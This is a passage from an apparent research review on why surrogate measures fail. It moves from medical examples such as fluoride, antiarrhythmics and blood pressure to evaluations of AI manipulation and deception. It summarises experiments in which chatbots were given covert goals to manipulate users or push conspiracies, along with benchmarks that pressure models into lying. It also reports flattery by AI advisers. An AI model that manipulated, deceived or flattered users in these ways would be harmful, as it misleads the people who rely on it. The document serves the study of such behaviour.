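Compared with placebo, fluoride raised median bone density by 35% in the lower spine and by 10–12% in the upper thigh bone. Women on fluoride nevertheless had 163 new spine fractures, against 136 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Outside the spine, they had 72 fractures, against 24 on placebo.

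Only 66 women on fluoride and 69 on placebo completed the trial, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But a review of the wider evidence, *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis* (Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues, 2000), also concluded that fluoride makes the lower spine denser without preventing spinal fractures, and that higher doses increase the risk of other fractures.

There are two likely reasons. The new bone may have been weaker than ordinary bone, which a density scan can't detect. Fluoride also affected different kinds of bone differently. It added to the spongy bone that makes up most of the spine, but density fell by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone made mainly of compact bone, so a spine scan would have been misleading about the arm.

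### How surrogates fail

In 1996 Fleming and the biostatistician David DeMets published diagrams showing how a surrogate can correlate with a target outcome and still mislead. The diagrams fall into three patterns: the surrogate is not on the causal path to the target outcome, it captures only one of several paths, or the treatment affects the target outcome without acting through the surrogate. Fleming used the diagrams again in his 2011 talk.

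A surrogate can predict an outcome without being one of its causes. Pregnant women with HIV are less likely to infect their babies if they have more CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell that the virus destroys. But Fleming and Powers explain that a drug that raised the mother's CD4 count late in pregnancy would not protect the baby. The amount of virus in her blood affects both her CD4 count and the risk of infection, and the drug would not reduce that amount.

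When a disease harms people by several paths, a surrogate that captures only one of them can make a treatment look better or worse than it is. In a trial of gamma-interferon for children with chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder, the drug reduced serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on how well the children's cells killed bacteria. The researchers had seriously considered using bacterial killing as the main outcome, which would have led them to conclude that the drug didn't work.

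The same weakness can make the worse of two treatments look better. In a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines, one reduced cases by 85% and the other by 58%, but the less effective vaccine produced stronger responses in two leading antibody tests. Fleming and Powers think the more effective vaccine probably worked partly through immune responses that those tests did not measure. Ranking AI models by a single score could put them in the wrong order for the same reason.

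The time at which a surrogate is measured matters even when the surrogate is on the main causal path to the outcome. The clot-dissolving drug reteplase restored good blood flow to the heart within 90 minutes in 60% of heart attack patients, compared with 45% for an older drug, alteplase. In a later trial of 15,000 patients, about 7% of patients on each drug died within 30 days. Fleming and Powers point out that reteplase had been behind at 30 minutes, with good blood flow in 27% of patients compared with 39% for alteplase. Nobody knew whether blood flow at 30 or 90 minutes mattered more for survival.

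CAST does not fit either of the first two patterns, because the drugs increased deaths. If irregular beats were merely a sign of a damaged heart, the two groups would have died at similar rates. If the beats were one cause of death among several, suppressing them would have prevented some deaths. A treatment can cause additional deaths only if it does harm independently of the surrogate or changes the surrogate beyond the point where further change helps. Fleming assigns both CAST and torcetrapib to the pattern in which the treatment acts independently of the surrogate, although investigators in neither trial could identify the exact mechanism.

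Fluoride's failure to prevent spinal fractures suggests that bone strength depends on more than density. The additional fractures elsewhere suggest that fluoride also weakened the skeleton through a mechanism separate from its effect on density.

A surrogate can predict outcomes well among individual patients in a trial even when the treatment causes harm by a route the surrogate doesn't measure. Fleming described a comparison of two doses of epoetin, a drug that raises haematocrit, the proportion of blood made up of red cells, in patients with kidney failure. In both groups, each additional 10 points of haematocrit was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. The higher dose raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points, so deaths would have been expected to fall by at least a quarter. Instead, they rose by 30%, probably in part because the drug promoted blood clots.

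### Blood pressure and stroke

Blood pressure is among the most trusted surrogates in medicine. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, tested it using data from 18 trials that compared blood pressure drugs with a placebo or no treatment. The trials covered all the main classes of the drugs, and each lasted at least six months.

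After allowing for a small amount of random error in the blood pressure measurements, the trial-level R² was 0.41 for systolic pressure and 0.64 for diastolic pressure, the pressure between heartbeats. The surrogate threshold effect, here the smallest blood pressure reduction that allows a confident prediction of fewer strokes, was 7.1 mmHg for systolic pressure and 2.4 mmHg for diastolic.

An R² of 0.41 is modest for a measure with this reputation, and small reductions in blood pressure are hard to interpret in individual trials. One trial lowered pressure by 5 mmHg and had only 4% fewer strokes, while another lowered it by 3 mmHg and had 23% fewer. Part of that difference is chance, since neither trial recorded more than about 200 strokes. Larger reductions predicted fewer strokes more reliably, with strokes falling by between 24% and 45% in every trial that lowered systolic pressure by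 at least 9 mmHg.

Blood pressure's usefulness as a surrogate is also specific to stroke. Using the same trials, Lassere and colleagues found no reduction in blood pressure large enough to predict fewer deaths from cardiovascular disease or from all causes. Manyara and colleagues quote a trial report that cites a much larger analysis, of 123 trials with 613,815 participants, in which strokes and deaths both fell in proportion to the reduction in blood pressure. The two results are compatible because, with enough trials, researchers can establish that lower pressure prevents deaths on average and still be unable to predict confidently what one new drug will do.

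Blood pressure became an accepted substitute outcome for stroke through trials that counted strokes, across drugs that lower pressure in different ways. This evidence covers drugs meant to lower blood pressure, not every treatment that happens to change it. Lassere and colleagues also warn that the thresholds may differ in trials where every patient takes a blood pressure drug or has heart failure.

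### Viral load and HIV

Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, is a surrogate for progression to AIDS and for death. It has a stronger biological basis than most surrogates, because the virus destroys the immune system and antiretroviral drugs work by suppressing the virus. *Human Immunodeficiency Virus-1 Infection* (2015), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, describes how researchers in 1996 and 1997 analysed data from more than 5,000 patients in several trials. They found that patients whose viral load fell after treatment were less likely to develop AIDS or die, at different stages of the disease and on different combinations of drugs.

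That evidence was mostly about individuals. A later analysis of 12 trials came closer to testing the surrogate at trial level. In trials where one treatment reduced viral load about three times as much as the other, it also slowed the disease more. Murray, Elashoff and colleagues (1999), in *The use of plasma HIV RNA as a study endpoint*, found from drug trial data that the size and duration of the reduction both mattered.

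Across 16 trials of nucleoside analogues, an early class of HIV drugs, each tenfold drop in viral load at 24 weeks was associated with a 51% lower rate of AIDS or death. But the same gap in viral load between two treatments could come with a large or small gap in how well they delayed AIDS or death, so the short-term change was an imperfect guide to which treatment was better.

Experts have disagreed about how much to trust this evidence. The FDA calls viral load a validated surrogate for antiretroviral drugs. In 2012 Fleming and Powers ranked it one level lower, as "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and only when the reduction is large and lasting. The FDA notes that all 13 HIV drugs approved on 24-week results since 1997 also suppressed the virus at 48 weeks and beyond. This shows that the drugs' effect on viral load lasts, but it is weaker evidence of benefit than a count of deaths.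 The FDA's guidance excludes treatments that aim to repair the immune damage without attacking the virus, whose benefit might not show up in viral load at all.

Fleming's remark that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least" applies to many of the successes. His example was colon cancer, where 18 trials showed that treatments that delay recurrence also prolong life. Recurrence is so close to death in the causal chain that measuring it saves researchers only a little time. In a manipulation study, a completed bank transfer would probably predict financial loss very well, but causing the transfer is almost as difficult and unethical as causing the loss.

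### Applying the patterns to AI manipulation

The table describes how each pattern could appear in a manipulation evaluation. The right-hand column contains hypotheses, which only experiments with people can test.

| Pattern | Medical example | Possible failure in a manipulation evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate is off the causal path | CD4 count and infection of the baby | A model uses more emotional appeals with distressed users, who also make worse decisions. A developer trains the appeals away, and the decisions don't improve. |
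| The surrogate captures one path, but other causes of the outcome stay the same | Bone density and spinal fractures | A chatbot strengthens belief in a bad investment, but users don't trust the seller, so few invest. |
| The treatment works by a path that the surrogate misses | Gamma-interferon and bacterial killing | A chatbot gains a user's trust without changing the belief on the questionnaire. The user later follows its advice on something else. |
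| The treatment affects the target outcome by a route of its own | Encainide, flecainide and torcetrapib | A chatbot makes users' medical beliefs more accurate, but it is so convenient that some of them put off seeing a doctor. |

CAST and ILLUMINATE are most relevant to claims that a model is safe, because in both trials the surrogate improved while more people died. False alarms are closer to the second row of the table.

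The analogy is weaker because chatbots are less stable than drugs. A 75 mg dose of sodium fluoride is the same substance in every patient and every year, and Lassere and colleagues could combine trials spanning four decades. A chatbot's replies depend on its instructions and on what the user has written so far, and they can also change when its developer replaces the model. Audiences change too, for instance as people learn to recognise a scam. A surrogate might therefore stop predicting harm before researchers had collected enough trials to validate it.

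DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, warn that a surrogate validated for one drug may not be valid for another in the same class, and that one validated in adults may not be valid in children. They discuss checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack tumours. In 24 trials of these drugs, the correlation between effects on tumour shrinkage and effects on survival was a modest 0.57, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.89. They caution against assuming that what researchers learned about tumour shrinkage with chemotherapy applies to drugs that work so differently. AI models, unlike drugs, change through updates, and evaluators have no agreed way to decide when an updated model is different enough that a measure must be validated again.

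The measurements also differ, because a participant can move a slider on a belief scale to please the researcher, while a patient can't change a viral load that way. Some medical measures are also open to this kind of influence. Fleming and Powers note that how far a patient walks in six minutes may depend on motivation, and they distinguish such tests from biological measurements. A stated belief is more like the walking test than a blood test, so the success of viral load is weak grounds for trusting stated beliefs.

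## From manipulative or deceptive output to changed beliefs

Counts of manipulative cues and rates of false statements are easy to collect because they require no human participants. They could replace experiments with people if models that used more cues or made more false statements also changed more people's beliefs. Studies that measured both the models' output and changes in people's beliefs have found only a weak and inconsistent connection.

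### How evaluators count manipulative cues

A cue count begins with a list of tactics. Akbulut and colleagues chose eight after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means blaming or disparaging an out-group
- making users doubt the people and institutions around them
- making users doubt their own perception
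- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A second language model, the judge, reads each reply and marks the cues it contains. The propensity score is the share of replies with at least one cue. A reply with one mild appeal to fear therefore counts the same as a reply with five cues.

The researchers checked the judge against human labels. It was right on 94.8% of clear examples labelled by outside experts. On a harder set, built from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched lay raters only 57% of the time. Experts then labelled a small sample of the hard cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the lay raters. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge is closer to expert opinion than the lay raters are. But 0.15 is barely better than chance, so even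 apart from any bias in the judge, there was little agreement about what counts as manipulation in borderline cases.

A judge's errors matter most when cues are rare. If a judge wrongly flagged 4% of clean replies and reported cues in 8.8% of all replies, more than 40% of the flagged replies would actually be clean.

The count also depends on who is talking to the model. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with simulated ones, the share of replies containing a cue more than doubled, from 30.3% to 64.5% when the model was instructed to manipulate and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it was not. The researchers think simulated users behave differently from real ones. Testing only with simulated users would have made the model look much more manipulative.

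### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). They randomly assigned the 10,101 participants to three roughly equal groups. The control group read flip cards, short written arguments that favoured one side. The other two groups had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which had a covert goal of promoting one side. With one of these groups, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues, and with the other they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

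Participants gave a score from 0 to 100 before and after. The score measured support for a proposal in the policy studies, the preferred split of a hypothetical $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a stable fund and a risky one in finance, and preference between two supplements in health. The researchers converted these scores into two yes-or-no outcomes. People who started on the promoted side, or exactly in the middle, had a "strengthened" belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. People who started on the other side had a "flipped" belief if they crossed the midpoint. A move from 49 to 51 could therefore count as a change, while a move from 60 to 79 did not.

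Each participant could then take two actions, one of which involved money. The percentages below come from the study's counts, and the last column comes from its tests, which correct for multiple comparisons.

| Domain and measure | Flip cards | AI with covert goal | AI with covert goal and instructed tactics | Detectable difference from flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | Both AI groups higher |
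| Belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | Both AI groups higher |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | Both AI groups higher |
| Donated part of bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% | None |
| **Finance:** belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | Both AI groups higher |
| Belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | Both AI groups higher |
| Asked to see a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | None |
| Staked extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | Both AI groups higher |
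| **Health:** belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | Covert goal alone lower |
| Belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | Instructed tactics higher |
| Asked to see a health adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | None |
| Gave up bonus for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | None |

The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations because they had not validated the judge elsewhere. Cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it did not. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed detectably between the two AI groups. The model had most of its advantage over the flip cards even without instructions to use tactics. For flipped beliefs, a covert goal alone accounted for about 14 of the 18 percentage points.

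The instructed tactics may still have changed some additional beliefs. The share of people whose belief flipped was three to four percentage points higher with them, and a rough calculation from the study's counts gives a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 10 points. More than tripling the cue rate clearly did not triple the effect, but the study is too small to rule out any effect from the additional cues.

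In the other two domains, instructed tactics made a detectable difference to three of the eight outcomes: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both belief measures in health. These differences can't be tied to the number of cues, because nobody counted cues in those domains. In health, the model with only a covert goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the flip cards did.

Akbulut and colleagues also examined individual tactics. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them in conversations that contained othering or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. No tactic was associated with what participants did afterwards. In Google DeepMind's announcement, King writes that certain tactics "may be more likely to result in harmful outcomes", but adds that this needs further research.

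These correlations are weak evidence for ranking tactics because the researchers did not assign the tactics at random. A model may appeal to guilt because a user is already resisting, in which case the resistance causes the appeal. Othering may be more common in conversations about policies on which opinions are easier to change. The researchers also tested many pairs of tactics and outcomes and did not report correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of the associations could be due to chance. To measure the effect of an appeal to fear, they would have to randomly assign whether a conversation includes one.

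### What the actions in the study represent

The policy results are only weak evidence that the AI could get people to sign a petition but not to donate. When the AI was not instructed to use any tactics, the odds ratio was 1.25 for both actions. The confidence interval was 1.06 to 1.48 for petitions and 0.98 to 1.58 for donations, so only the petition interval excluded 1. Far fewer people donated than signed, which makes an effect of the same relative size harder to detect.

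The petition result also overlaps with the belief result. The researchers offered each participant a petition that matched their final stance, but counted a signature only if that stance was the one the AI or the flip cards had promoted. Participants who ended up on the other side could not give a signature that counted. Moving people to the promoted side therefore raises the count, even if nobody becomes more willing to act on their views.

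The study's counts allow a rough estimate of how much changed stances contributed to the increase in signatures. If everyone who started on the promoted side or in the middle finished on the promoted side, then about 69% of the flip-card group and 77% of each AI group finished there, and 49% of the flip-card participants who finished there signed. At that same rate, about 38% of each AI group would have signed, compared with 34% of the flip-card group. The actual figures for the AI groups were 39% and 40%, so changed stances alone could explain more than half of the increase.

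In finance, the action that changed was not clearly harmful. British and American participants could keep an extra pound or dollar or stake it on the investment strategy they had just chosen. They would supposedly double the money if the strategy did well, keep it if the strategy stagnated, and lose half if it did badly. If the strategy is equally likely to do well or badly, this is a favourable bet. In some conversations the model had also promoted the low-risk fund. Staking the bonus shows confidence in the strategy, and that confidence may have grown because the conversation helped people understand the task. Akbulut and colleagues offer a similar possible explanation for the large effects in finance.

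Asking for an adviser is even harder to interpret. The researchers treat it as a commitment to the chosen portfolio or supplement, but a professional's opinion is also one of the better protections against bad advice. If the AI had increased these requests, it would have been unclear whether the increase was a bad sign.

The non-profits, funds and supplements were all fictitious, so participants had no experience of them, either first-hand or through friends. The researchers also stopped participants from leaving the browser window to look up the non-profits. Opinions formed from a few lines of text are probably easier to change than opinions about a familiar product, so the measured effects on beliefs could be larger than they would be for real products and organisations. The effects on donations could be smaller, because participants may have been reluctant to give money to an organisation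 they had never heard of.

### Differences between domains and countries

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that manipulation was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but this ranking depends on the flip cards used for comparison as well as on the model. When the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics, the odds ratio for strengthened beliefs was 4.76 in finance, 1.46 in policy and 1.04 in health. Yet the share of participants whose beliefs strengthened was lowest in finance, at 49%, compared with 56% in policy and 59% in health. Finance has the largest odds ratio because its flip cards, which presented the views of financial analysts, strengthened the beliefs of only 17% of readers. The health cards, presented as reviews by people who had tried the supplements, strengthened the beliefs of 58%.

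Participants who met the version without instructed tactics also found it less helpful and more repetitive in health, rating its helpfulness at 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.9 in finance and 4.3 in policy. The researchers suspect that the model's safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The low health results may therefore reflect this model's safeguards, so they are little evidence that people resist manipulation about their health. A model with weaker safeguards might do better.

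Outcomes in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while outcomes in the UK and the US did not detectably differ in 7 of 12. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to take the actions. An evaluator who used belief strengthening to predict where participants would act most would have been wrong.

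These comparisons combine all three groups, including people who only read flip cards, so they show how often people in each country changed their minds or took an action, not how much the AI influenced them. Indian participants may have been more willing to donate or to try a supplement, whoever suggested it. The topics and the sums of money also differed by country. The results are a good reason to test in more than one country, but they don't show where the model was most manipulative.

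### Detecting manipulation in everyday advice

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested manipulation detectors on conversations that look more like ordinary chatbot use. The 1,035 participants, from the US and the UK, each chose a practical question, such as whether to start investing or whether mental health apps help. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges, and rated the statement again. In some conversations the model had a hidden harmful aim, such as steering the user towards paid products or greater dependence on the chatbot. In others it had a hidden benign aim or none. The researchers also varied whether the model received a profile of the user. They call their taxonomy and data set PUPPET.

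The researchers then took the prompts from four existing systems for detecting manipulation or persuasion and had GPT-4o use them to score every conversation. This gave each conversation nine scores, for qualities such as manipulative strategies, truthfulness and fairness. Eight of the scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the participant's belief change, none distinguishable from zero. Only the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5, was correlated with belief change, at 0.14, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation.

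This test measured the size of the change regardless of its direction, so a person who moved away from the chatbot's position counted the same as one who moved toward it. This could make a detector that predicted successful manipulation look worse than it is. But the persuasiveness rating did no better when the researchers took direction into account, with a correlation of 0.10.

Another possible explanation is that the changes were mostly noise, since the median change was close to zero and the average was a rise of 3.3 points. Shen and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They gave four language models the transcript, the statement and the participant's first rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so this material did help predict whose ratings would change. Some of the useful information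 may have been simple, such as a first rating of 95, which leaves little room to rise, or a user typing "you've convinced me". The detectors looked for tactics in the conversation, but the tactics did not predict the changes.

The models were less reliable at predicting how far people's beliefs would move. The abstract says they systematically underestimated belief change, but the results differ by model. Without the participants' profiles, GPT-4o predicted an average rise of 2.0 points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B predicted 5.5 and 6.1. Of two evaluators using different models, one could therefore have overestimated a chatbot's influence while the other underestimated it.

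### How deception benchmarks score a lie

Unlike cue counts, deception benchmarks must distinguish lies from honest mistakes. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), evaluators first pressure the model to lie about a fact, then ask about the same fact three times without pressure. They treat consistent answers as the model's belief, and count a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief to contradict.

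*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) looks for contradictions without pressuring the model. The researchers ask a long question about a chain of linked items with one broken link, then a shorter question that depends on the same link. If the model treats the chain as complete in the long question but recognises the gap in the short one, they classify the contradiction as fabrication.

Newer benchmarks test models in work situations. *DecepEval* (2026) contains 1,532 test cases in 28 professional scenarios, each with a neutral version and a version that adds a reason to deceive, such as pressure or an incentive. Across nine leading models, these additions increased deception, even in models that rarely deceived in the neutral versions. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests models that use software tools to carry out tasks. It scores each claim when the model makes it and tracks whether the model later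 corrects it. The timing would matter because a real listener might act before the correction arrives.

None of these scores depends on whether anyone believes the lie. Some researchers model belief with a hypothetical listener. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) describes a listener who assigns probability 1 − ε to each factual claim the model makes, where ε is a small allowance for error. If ε is 0.05, the listener is 95% sure of every claim, however implausible it is and however often the speaker has been wrong. A measure of false belief calculated this way adds little information to the statements themselves.

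How often a model lies and how often its lies succeed can also depend on different factors. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, which tests models in eight areas of customer service. The customer's initial trust in the model had little effect on how often it lied but a strong effect on whether the lies succeeded. Further training could also affect the two differently, so a developer who trained a model to lie less often might find that its remaining lies worked better.

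### Experiments that measure false beliefs

In their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues measured how often each model made false claims and how far participants' beliefs moved. The table covers the conversations in which they instructed the model to argue for the conspiracy.

| Model | Claims that were plainly false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |
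| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |

False claims predict belief change fairly well across all seven points, but much of the fit depends on the two most truthful models. A straight line accounts for about 46% of the variation in belief change with those models and about 18% without them. These figures are a crude version of the trial-level R² used in medicine, since the points come from separate experiments with different instructions. Among the three models with the largest shares of false claims, the relationship is reversed. Gemini's share was more than twice Claude's, but Gemini moved beliefs less.

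The two most truthful models differ from the others partly because they did not always argue for the conspiracy. GPT-5.2 complied with its instructions in only 21% of conversations. GPT-4o with the accuracy instruction complied in 85%, and in the other 15% it lowered belief by an average of 14 points. When it complied, it had 64% of the standard model's effect. A very low rate of false claims thus partly reflects how often a model declines to promote the conspiracy, and is a poor indicator of its effect on belief when it complies. In the first experiment, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 points, compared with 13.6 points overall.

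The same rate of falsehood can also produce very different amounts of false belief. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser, GPT-4.5 instructed to argue for a particular answer. One version of the adviser argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, so a deception benchmark would give it the worst possible score every time. In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. When this adviser disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth.

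This decline depended on feedback. When the researchers withheld the correct answers, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. Outside a study, people often ask about things they can't check, or learn only years later whether the advice was good.

False answers were also more persuasive from an adviser with a good record than from one with a mixed record. In the fifth conversation of the first experiment, an adviser arguing for a false answer persuaded 96% of students if it had been right four times before, and 71% if it had been right half the time. Both figures are high partly because Jones and colleagues chose a question on which each student was unsure. They estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. Overall, people tended to rely heavily on the advisers from the start. Their trust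 did not gradually grow when an adviser was accurate, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of errors. With all versions of the adviser combined, false answers persuaded 82% of students and true ones 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the four experiments, true answers were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

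The way a model delivers misinformation also affects whether people believe it. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers questioned participants about a robbery and included misleading details. A written survey produced false memories in 21.6% of responses, a chatbot with a fixed script in 26.8%, and a chatbot based on a language model in 36.4%. The language model chatbot also told participants that their wrong answers were correct, and a count of misleading questions would not include this feedback. A week later, the rate for this chatbot was about the same, at 36.8%.

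A measure called false trust scores listeners directly. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines it as the share of AI answers that users judged correct but that were actually wrong:

False trust = (answers judged correct that are wrong) / (all answers judged correct)

False trust is the share of the answers a user accepts that are wrong. If a user accepts 60 answers and 20 of them are wrong, false trust is 33%. In an experiment with 25 people per condition, false trust was much higher when the AI only argued for its answer than when it gave the case for and against. The measure depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. If every answer is wrong, false trust is 100% even for a user who accepts only one answer in fifty, so evaluators also need to report how many answers people accept.

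Evaluators' lists may omit some influential behaviour. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most associated with an adviser's success, yet it is not among the eight cues that Google DeepMind counted. This association is observational, like those for fear and guilt. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) had no influence on changes of opinion, although it did affect how people experienced the conversation. But sycophancy was present in nearly all of the conversations, so it can't explain why some people changed their minds and others didn't. Measuring its effect would require a comparison with a model that does not flatter its users.

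## Ratings of persuasiveness and simulated audiences

An experiment that measures changes in belief needs a control group and often hundreds of participants. Evaluators can spend much less by asking people whether a message is convincing or whether it changed their mind, or by having a language model judge the message or simulate the audience. Each answer is a surrogate for a change in belief, which is itself usually a surrogate for harm.

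### Asking whether a message is convincing

Designers of health campaigns often choose between draft messages by asking people to rate them. In *Tailored Cigarette Warning Messages*, for example, people rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with three statements, such as "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke". Researchers call the result perceived message effectiveness.

In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons in which researchers had both ratings of two messages and measurements of their actual effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of them, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from 50% to 66%. The ratings may carry some information, but even at the top of that range, the higher-rated message would be less effective about a third of the time.

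People can notice a difference between two messages without being affected by it. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had an OpenAI model replace emotive words in ten headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news outlet. Conservative raters who saw both versions side by side judged the softened ones less biased against conservatives (59.4 versus 63.1 on a 100-point scale). But when 176 Republicans read only one version of each headline, they did not trust the softened versions more than the originals.

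Ratings can also move in the opposite direction to persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), some participants learned how AI works by role-playing a language model in training. When they later met persuasive AI agents, their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower than the control group's. Yet they rated the agents slightly more persuasive (5.21 against 4.85, just short of statistical significance), and the gap was wider for an agent in a hotel scenario (5.23 against 4.44). An evaluator with only the ratings might have concluded that the exercise made people more vulnerable.

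### Why a high correlation can rank messages wrongly

Defenders of persuasiveness ratings point out that the ratings correlate with real effects. A meta-analysis by Dillard, Weber and Vail, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007), found an average correlation of 0.41 between ratings and attitudes across 40 cases, after correcting upward for measurement error. Noar and colleagues reviewed six studies that followed people who had seen tobacco education messages. Higher ratings predicted stronger intentions to quit (r = 0.26) and more quitting (r = 0.20). *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* reports that data from two surveys of about 200 people each were more consistent with ratings influencing persuasion than with the reverse.

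O'Keefe replied that these correlations use the wrong unit of analysis. They are measured across individuals, but choosing between messages requires knowing whether messages with higher average ratings also have larger average effects. This is the counterpart of the trial-level association in medicine. Across 35 studies, O'Keefe found an average message-level correlation of −0.05.

He illustrated the problem with invented scores. Five people read message A and five others read message B. Each person rates the message they read, and researchers then measure its actual effect on them.

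| | A: rating | A: effect | B: rating | B: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | 90 | 85 | 85 | 90 |
| | 80 | 75 | 75 | 80 |
| | 70 | 65 | 65 | 70 |
| | 60 | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| | 50 | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| **Average** | **70** | **65** | **65** | **70** |

Across the ten people, ratings and effects correlate at 0.94. But message A has the higher average rating and message B has the larger average effect, so ranking the messages by rating gives the wrong order.

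To see how this happens, take each person's distance from the overall average, which is 67.5 for both scores. Multiply the distance for the rating by the distance for the effect, and add up the ten products. The total has two parts:

- Differences among readers of the same message contribute 2,000. Within each message, readers lie 20 or 10 points above the message's average, exactly on it, or 10 or 20 points below, and they do so on both scores. The products are 400, 100, 0, 100 and 400, which makes 1,000 per message.
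- The difference between the messages contributes −62.5. A's average is 2.5 points above the overall average for ratings and 2.5 below it for effects, and B's is the reverse. Each of the ten people therefore adds 2.5 × −2.5 = −6.25.

Dividing by the total variation, which is 2,062.5 for each score, gives the correlation:

r = (2,000 − 62.5) / 2,062.5 ≈ 0.94

Readers of the same message differ by up to 40 points, while the messages differ by only 5, so the correlation comes almost entirely from differences between readers. O'Keefe gives a second set of scores, also with a correlation of 0.94, in which message A scores higher on both measures. The correlation among individuals therefore doesn't show which message works better.

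O'Keefe suggests that ratings may mostly reflect how ready people already are to change. A smoker who has set a date for quitting may find anti-smoking advertisements convincing and then quit, even if the advertisements had no influence. In several studies, smokers who had tried to quit before gave the advertisements higher ratings, which fits this explanation.

Some individual studies do find that messages with higher ratings have larger effects. *Targeted Versus Nontargeted Communication About Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems* compared a targeted message with two general ones in three groups of smokers. In one group, the targeted message received lower ratings and led to weaker intentions to quit. In another, it received higher ratings, but intentions did not detectably differ.

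A study of one chatbot can't validate persuasiveness ratings as a way to compare chatbots, however many participants it has. Measuring attitudes directly is a safer substitute for measuring behaviour, because *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* found that messages' relative effects on attitudes and behaviour were similar.

### Asking people whether they changed their mind

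Evaluators could instead ask participants whether a conversation changed their opinion. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, compared such questions with randomised experiments. In one case, they told Americans that a fellow legislator had accused Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state politician, of making inappropriate sexual comments. They then asked whether this changed how likely participants were to support him. 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to, while 57% of Republicans reported no change.

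The experiment, in which only some people read about the accusation, showed almost the opposite. The accusation changed Democrats' support by 0.02 points on a seven-point scale and lowered Republicans' support by 2.01 points. Many Democrats had probably used the question to express their existing dislike of Cornish. Graham and Coppock tested this explanation by letting some respondents state their level of support first, which reduced the share reporting any change by ten percentage points across the topics they studied.

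They recommend asking people their current opinion, then what it would have been without the information. For Cornish, this gave a drop of 0.49 points among Democrats and 1.07 among Republicans, which was still inaccurate but much closer. According to the paper's *Errata*, the direct question got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of 20 comparisons, and the alternative did so in 3. Some experimental effects were too close to zero for their direction to be certain.

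These results matter most for surveys of a chatbot's existing users, which have no control group. If 30% of users say a chatbot made them more favourable to a policy, many of them may have favoured it all along. People also tend to remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were, so some of the other 70% may have changed their views without noticing.

### Agreement without belief

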